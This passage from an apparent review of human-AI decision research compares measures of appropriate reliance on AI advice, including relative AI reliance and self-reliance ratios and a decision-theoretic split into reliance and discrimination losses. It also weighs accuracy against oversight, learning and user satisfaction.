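Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. They argue that when someone gives the same answer before and after seeing the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The measure has two parts:

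relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In the example, relative AI reliance is 22 out of 26 (85%) with design X and 12 out of 26 (46%) with design Y. Relative self-reliance is 1 out of 14 (7%) with X and 11 out of 14 (79%) with Y. Choosing a winner requires deciding how much each ratio should count.

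Adding relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance gives a rough check on discernment. A person who follows the AI on a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%. Random switching therefore gives a total of 100%, whatever its rate. Design X totals 92%, slightly worse than switching at random, and design Y totals 125%.

This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on half of the reviews shown. Relative self-reliance without explanations was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, and the total of about 101% suggests that people mostly kept their first answers whether or not the AI was right.

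Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 39% (*p* = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell slightly, to 69%, but the change was not significant. The researchers concluded that people were not simply following the AI more often. The sum of the two ratios rose to 108%, but each ratio has a standard error of about three points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

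Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it leads to complementary performance. By that definition, neither group in their experiment relied on the AI appropriately. The person in the example doesn't either, because their 73 correct answers are fewer than the AI's 76.

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions in practice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people who saw examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no examples. Researchers who reported only one ratio could have called the examples a success or a failure, depending on which one they chose.

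The ratios require a first answer from every participant. This turns every condition into a version of the answer-first design, so they are of little use for comparing answer-first with immediate advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and in 20 of them people answered before seeing the advice in at least part of the study. Of the 22, ten used the two ratios, ten used the traditional outcome-based definition, and two used a third approach based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. When someone corrects a mistake after getting correct advice, the terms for this under the three approaches are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" respectively.

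### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues turn the idea of strategy-graded reliance into a calculation. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. This decision-maker always chooses the better bet. The calculation has four steps, shown here for the dishes:

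1. Find the score from always following the better of the two. Here that is the AI, with 76 correct answers.
2. Find the rational decision-maker's score. Following the AI on unfamiliar dishes and the person on familiar ones gives 50 + 24 + 8 = 82. Combining the two sources of advice is therefore worth at most six more correct answers.
3. Find the best score the rational decision-maker could get while following the AI as often as the real person did. For design X, that means following it on 35 disagreements, the 30 unfamiliar dishes and five familiar ones, which gives 79. For design Y, it means following it on 15 unfamiliar dishes, which gives 73.
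4. Split the shortfall in two. The gap between steps 2 and 3 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between step 3 and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the maximum benefit of combining the two, which is six here, to compare experiments. The table shows the losses before this division, as numbers of correct answers.

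| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73 | 73 |
| Overreliance | 96% | 54% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 18% |
| Sensible choices, given only overall records | 35 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Sensible choices, given the kind of dish as well | 25 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 85% | 46% |
| Relative self-reliance | 7% | 79% |
| Reliance loss | 3 | 9 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 | 0 |

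The rational decision-maker follows the AI on 75% of disagreements. The person does so on 88% with design X and 38% with design Y, so by this definition they rely on the AI too much with X and too little with Y. By the usual definition, they seem to rely on it too much with Y as well, because overreliance (54%) is much higher than underreliance (18%). Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in real experiments. People do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, yet researchers say the main problem is that people accept its wrong advice.

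The right remedy depends on this distinction. People using design Y might do better if they learned how accurate the AI is on unfamiliar dishes, while those using design X need help recognising the dishes on which the AI is likely to be wrong.

The result can change again if one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. If following wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, following the AI is worthwhile only when it is more than five-sixths (83%) likely to be right. It is 80% likely to be right on the unfamiliar dishes, so the rational decision-maker would never follow it on those dishes when they disagree. The person would then rely on the AI too much with both designs, though the mistakes would do far less harm with Y.

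Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between answering before seeing the advice and seeing it immediately. The new analysis found that answering first brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance but slightly increased the discrimination loss. In the meal experiment, by contrast, forcing seemed to make people more discerning.

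They also re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from the participants' answers. No design could have produced much complementary performance in that experiment, so the lack of it was not good evidence against any design.

The main weakness of the method is that the rational decision-maker's score is hard to estimate. Each text or photograph is different, so researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on many copies of the same case. In the main analyses, Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as if they were the true probabilities. For a case that occurs only once, this amounts to giving the rational decision-maker the answer in advance, the kind of hindsight that Fok and Weld wanted to avoid. The discrimination loss may therefore include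 mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which reduces this problem, and report that their conclusions held.

### Which measure should decide?

The best argument for measuring accuracy is that the people affected by a decision usually care most about whether it is right. A wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient if the doctor reached it independently. For a one-off decision with an AI that will remain available, it is hard to find a better goal than accuracy weighted by the harm each kind of mistake does.

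If accuracy is the only measure, though, the person can be unnecessary. In every row of the table for the meal task, people were less accurate than the AI alone, so the most accurate option was to use neither design and let the AI decide. Organisations may still want a person involved because the law requires it or to catch the AI's mistakes. Fok and Weld doubt that a person who trusts the AI blindly provides any meaningful oversight. If the person's job is to catch mistakes, how they respond when the AI is wrong matters more than their average accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason to look at these cases separately, because leading someone to abandon a right answer is worse than failing to correct a wrong one.

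Learning matters most where people will sometimes work without the AI or have to judge its advice. In their 2024 paper on the exercise task, Buçinca and colleagues note that workers learn a great deal informally, such as by asking a coworker for help with a hard decision. An AI that supplies the answer may replace the coworker without teaching anything. They also draw on self-determination theory, which holds that feeling competent is one of three basic psychological needs that affect performance and well-being at work. A tool that stops people from becoming more skilled could therefore make them less motivated as well as less able.

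A small loss of accuracy now can be worthwhile if the learning lasts. In the other exercise experiment, people who saw contrasts with a likely wrong answer scored two percentage points lower on the 14 main questions than those who saw one-sided explanations, but eight points higher on the later test. Taken at face value, they lost about 0.3 of a correct answer during the session and gained 0.08 on each later question, so four later decisions without the AI would make up for the loss. However, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the later test came in the same session, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

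Satisfaction matters because a design cannot prevent mistakes if people stop using it. In the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient 42% of the time without the AI and 57% of the time with forcing designs. If 7% of users gave up on a forcing tool and worked without the AI, average accuracy would fall to 56%, the same as if everyone used a standard design.

But satisfaction ratings are only a rough guide to whether people will use a system. Participants in the meal experiment rated how much they would like to use a system frequently after only a few minutes with it, and they did not have to act on their answer. Careful users may also give low ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often (*r* = 0.425) and made more use of its explanations, whereas people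 who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. A developer who tried to maximise these ratings might favour users who read the AI's argument over those who check the facts.

There is very little evidence about voluntary use. The closest comes from the exercise task, where people with low Need for Cognition scores seldom pressed the button for help. This shows that many people will not ask for advice when it takes even one extra click, but they might still keep using a tool that made them answer first. In the meal experiment, forcing did not significantly lower low scorers' ratings. To find out whether people give up tools they dislike, researchers would have to let them choose between designs over weeks of ordinary work and record which ones they keep using.
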